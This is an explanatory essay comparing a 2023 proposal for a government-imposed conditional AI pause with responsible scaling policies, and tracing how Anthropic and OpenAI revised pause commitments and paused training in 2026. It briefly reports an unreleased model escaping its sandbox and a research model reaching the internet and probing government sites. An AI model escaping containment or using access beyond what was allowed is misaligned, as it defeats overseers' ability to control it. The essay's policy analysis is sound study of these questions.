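The way voters acted on this pressure gives some support to the author's worry about nuance. They decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres against the industry. Limiting data centres slows AI whether or not any model is dangerous, so it resembles an unconditional pause more than a conditional one. Yet Hashim also expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, which is much closer to what the author wanted. If it passes, the prediction of deadlock will look wrong, at least for the United States. But the law would still need Trump's signature, and Hashim is optimistic largely because of the size of the Democratic majorities, which AI may have done little to produce.

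The disadvantage that the author thought decisive was the effect on safety teams inside labs, and polls and elections cannot show whether those teams are choosing worse projects, losing arguments they should win or keeping quiet in front of colleagues. Public statements are also ambiguous. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. These leaders may mean it, or they may be trying to look good to a worried public, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

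## How does the proposal compare with responsible scaling policies, and what became of them?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely and what it will do, including pausing, if its models exceed them. Anthropic issued the first one on 19 September 2023, six days before the anonymous author's post. METR, then called ARC Evals, outlined the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* the day after the post. In the post, the author mentions responsible scaling only in connection with the Californian bill SB 294, but in the comments they called Anthropic's policy a conditional pause.

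The proposal's mechanism is much the same as that of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). The main difference is that the author wanted governments to impose the pause, while an RSP is a company's promise about its own conduct.

### A promise compared with a law

| | The post | METR's outline | Anthropic's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the pause | Governments | Each developer, as a first step before regulation | Anthropic |
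| What triggers it | A set score on danger tests | Limits that each developer sets | Warning signs of the next risk level, if safeguards aren't ready |
| What ends it | Evidence that the developer has the risk under control | Better protective measures | The missing safeguards, or a finding that the test was too cautious |
| Who checks | Officials, using fairly standard tests | The developer, with outside scrutiny | Anthropic, reporting to its board and a trust that helps oversee it |
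| If rivals don't stop | The rules bind them too | The developer may continue if it admits this is unsafe | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |

ARC Evals agreed with the author about regulation. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw RSPs as practice for binding rules. Companies would try out the tests, outsiders would criticise them, and governments could later hire the people who had run the tests.

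Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe or had an overall success rate of 50% on a set of autonomy tasks. A model that could meet either threshold after extra training costing less than 1% of the original run also counted as level 3. This partly addresses the warning from Kinniment and colleagues that a model may score low only because nobody has prepared it properly.

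A 50% trigger comes earlier than the author's 10 tasks out of 12, but it imposed weaker requirements. Anthropic thought a level 3 model was unlikely to steal its own weights or survive in the outside world, so the safeguards it required before further training were mainly protection against human thieves. If those safeguards were ready, training could continue past the threshold without a pause. Releasing the model required more, including a long attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from it.

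Anthropic also planned a safety margin. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), and it aimed for tests that would trigger about sixfold before the danger level. A model that just missed the trigger could grow at most fourfold before the next test, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 short of that level. This is a worked-out version of the author's very sensitive trigger. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict such margins with its methods. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

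If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could then decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy with its board's approval and resume. Cautious tests produce false alarms, so a policy needs some way to correct them. But under Anthropic's policy, the company that wants to resume also decides whether the alarm was false. Under the author's proposal, it would have to satisfy a regulator. If a model was found to have already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

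The policies differed most on when rivals' actions could justify continuing development. ARC Evals suggested that a developer might continue if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower. It covered a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, that was about to cause a global catastrophe, but not an ordinary competitor that continued development.

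Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed a way round this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a danger test would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. All would resume once they had analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett considered several versions, from a voluntary one backed by public pressure to a legal requirement, and warned that agreements between companies might break competition law. The legal version is close to the author's proposal, but stricter, because it also stops developers whose own models have passed.

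### The dispute of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their RSPs. Siméon Campos replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies did not specify how much risk was acceptable, which ordinary risk management requires. Other critics feared that governments would accept company promises in place of laws.

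On 26 October ARC Evals edited its outline in response to such worries. It did not want readers to think that RSPs could replace regulation, or that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate, reliable global pause. Its staff disagreed on both questions.

Holden Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready* (2023) around the same time. Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals with the wording of the outline and is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky would have paused AI worldwide immediately if the decision had been theirs alone, but was unsure about a pause that only some developers obeyed. Karnofsky thought RSPs were a good compromise between people who disagreed about the danger.

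The anonymous author makes a bolder claim than Karnofsky, who supported RSPs because an immediate global pause was not available. The author preferred a conditional pause to an immediate temporary one even with feasibility set aside. The author's argument about giving safety researchers stronger models to study would still apply if a reliable global halt were possible, whereas Karnofsky's argument for settling for less would not.

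### How Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic dropped the autonomy trigger first. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that abilities at that level needed them. It also added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But the promise to pause remained through version 2.2, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

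It ended on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the racing objection, now made by a developer. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

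Another reason was that Anthropic might not be able to meet its requirements. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which called the strictest of the report's security standards "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to reach such a standard before continuing might have to pause indefinitely. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

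Such a promise also gives a company a strong incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and unclear evidence makes it easier to avoid doing so. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. The independent examiner in the author's proposal would have less reason to overlook a crossed threshold. But companies still couldn't meet an impossible security standard, so the pause might last for years.

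Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as its public bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases outsiders must review it. If Anthropic justifies continuing partly by the risks that rivals would create anyway, it must explain this in the report and get approval from its board and the trust. This resembles the exception ARC Evals suggested in 2023, but Anthropic doesn't have to exhaust other options first.

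Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a very capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is almost exactly Alexander's surgical pause. Anthropic will also delay if all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though any company can do that without a policy.

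It is fair to call this a broken promise, even though Anthropic had always expected to revise the policy. In 2023 it told the public that it was committed to pausing and would manage its finances so that it could afford to. Such a commitment is useful only if it still holds when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected trouble. Announcing the change was better than quietly weakening the definitions. The successes Anthropic lists don't include a pause, but the earlier versions did bring real benefits, chiefly better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months.

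Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if, among other things, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

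Anthropic declared a threshold crossed before it had a model that clearly qualified, which suggests that removing the penalty made it easier to be candid. The company's plan for this threshold calls for security research, logging of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, but not a halt.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's counterpart to an RSP is its Preparedness Framework, whose highest risk level is "Critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI planned to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and was slowing work on it.

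A wider pause followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward.

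The evidence about Astra makes this pause the closest any company has come to the author's design. OpenAI had set a danger threshold in advance and acted when it could not show that a model was below it, which is more cautious than waiting for a failed test. But the security incident alone might have been enough to cause the pause, so it isn't clear how much the threshold contributed. OpenAI also chose what to stop and when to resume.

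OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, the company halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its latest models, while ChatGPT and other public products continued. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but, in the words of the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar".

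OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that frontier training had resumed without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company now also required evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It did not restart the training run in which the September incident occurred.

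The condition for ending this pause was like the author's, but the trigger was something a model had done rather than a test of what it could do. Waiting for an incident is riskier, although this one revealed a weakness in OpenAI's containment that a test of the model's abilities might have missed. One of the author's main reasons for pausing late was the chance to study powerful models, which OpenAI temporarily gave up by halting evaluation. This hardly matters over eleven days, but it would in a long pause if running the model were itself dangerous.

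Anthropic slowed down without a failed test or an incident. In September its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities needed to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait applies regardless of test results,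 so it is more like a speed limit than a conditional pause.

Amodei says six weeks is a lot in this industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also limits what a company will do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he proposes a law to regulate its pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic had asked in June for an agreement among several leading labs, with rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. The author, ARC Evals and GovAI had tried to answer much the same questions in 2023.

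No law required any of these pauses, and no law in force sets a test score at which a developer must stop. As Anthropic describes them, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could make a promise to pause enforceable, but Anthropic complies through a separate document rather than its RSP. The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. The EU code comes closest to a conditional pause, because companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they set themselves. Amodei considers the existing transparency laws insufficient and wants governments to block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards,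 according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That power would keep a dangerous model off the market, but the author also wanted to stop its developer from making it more capable.
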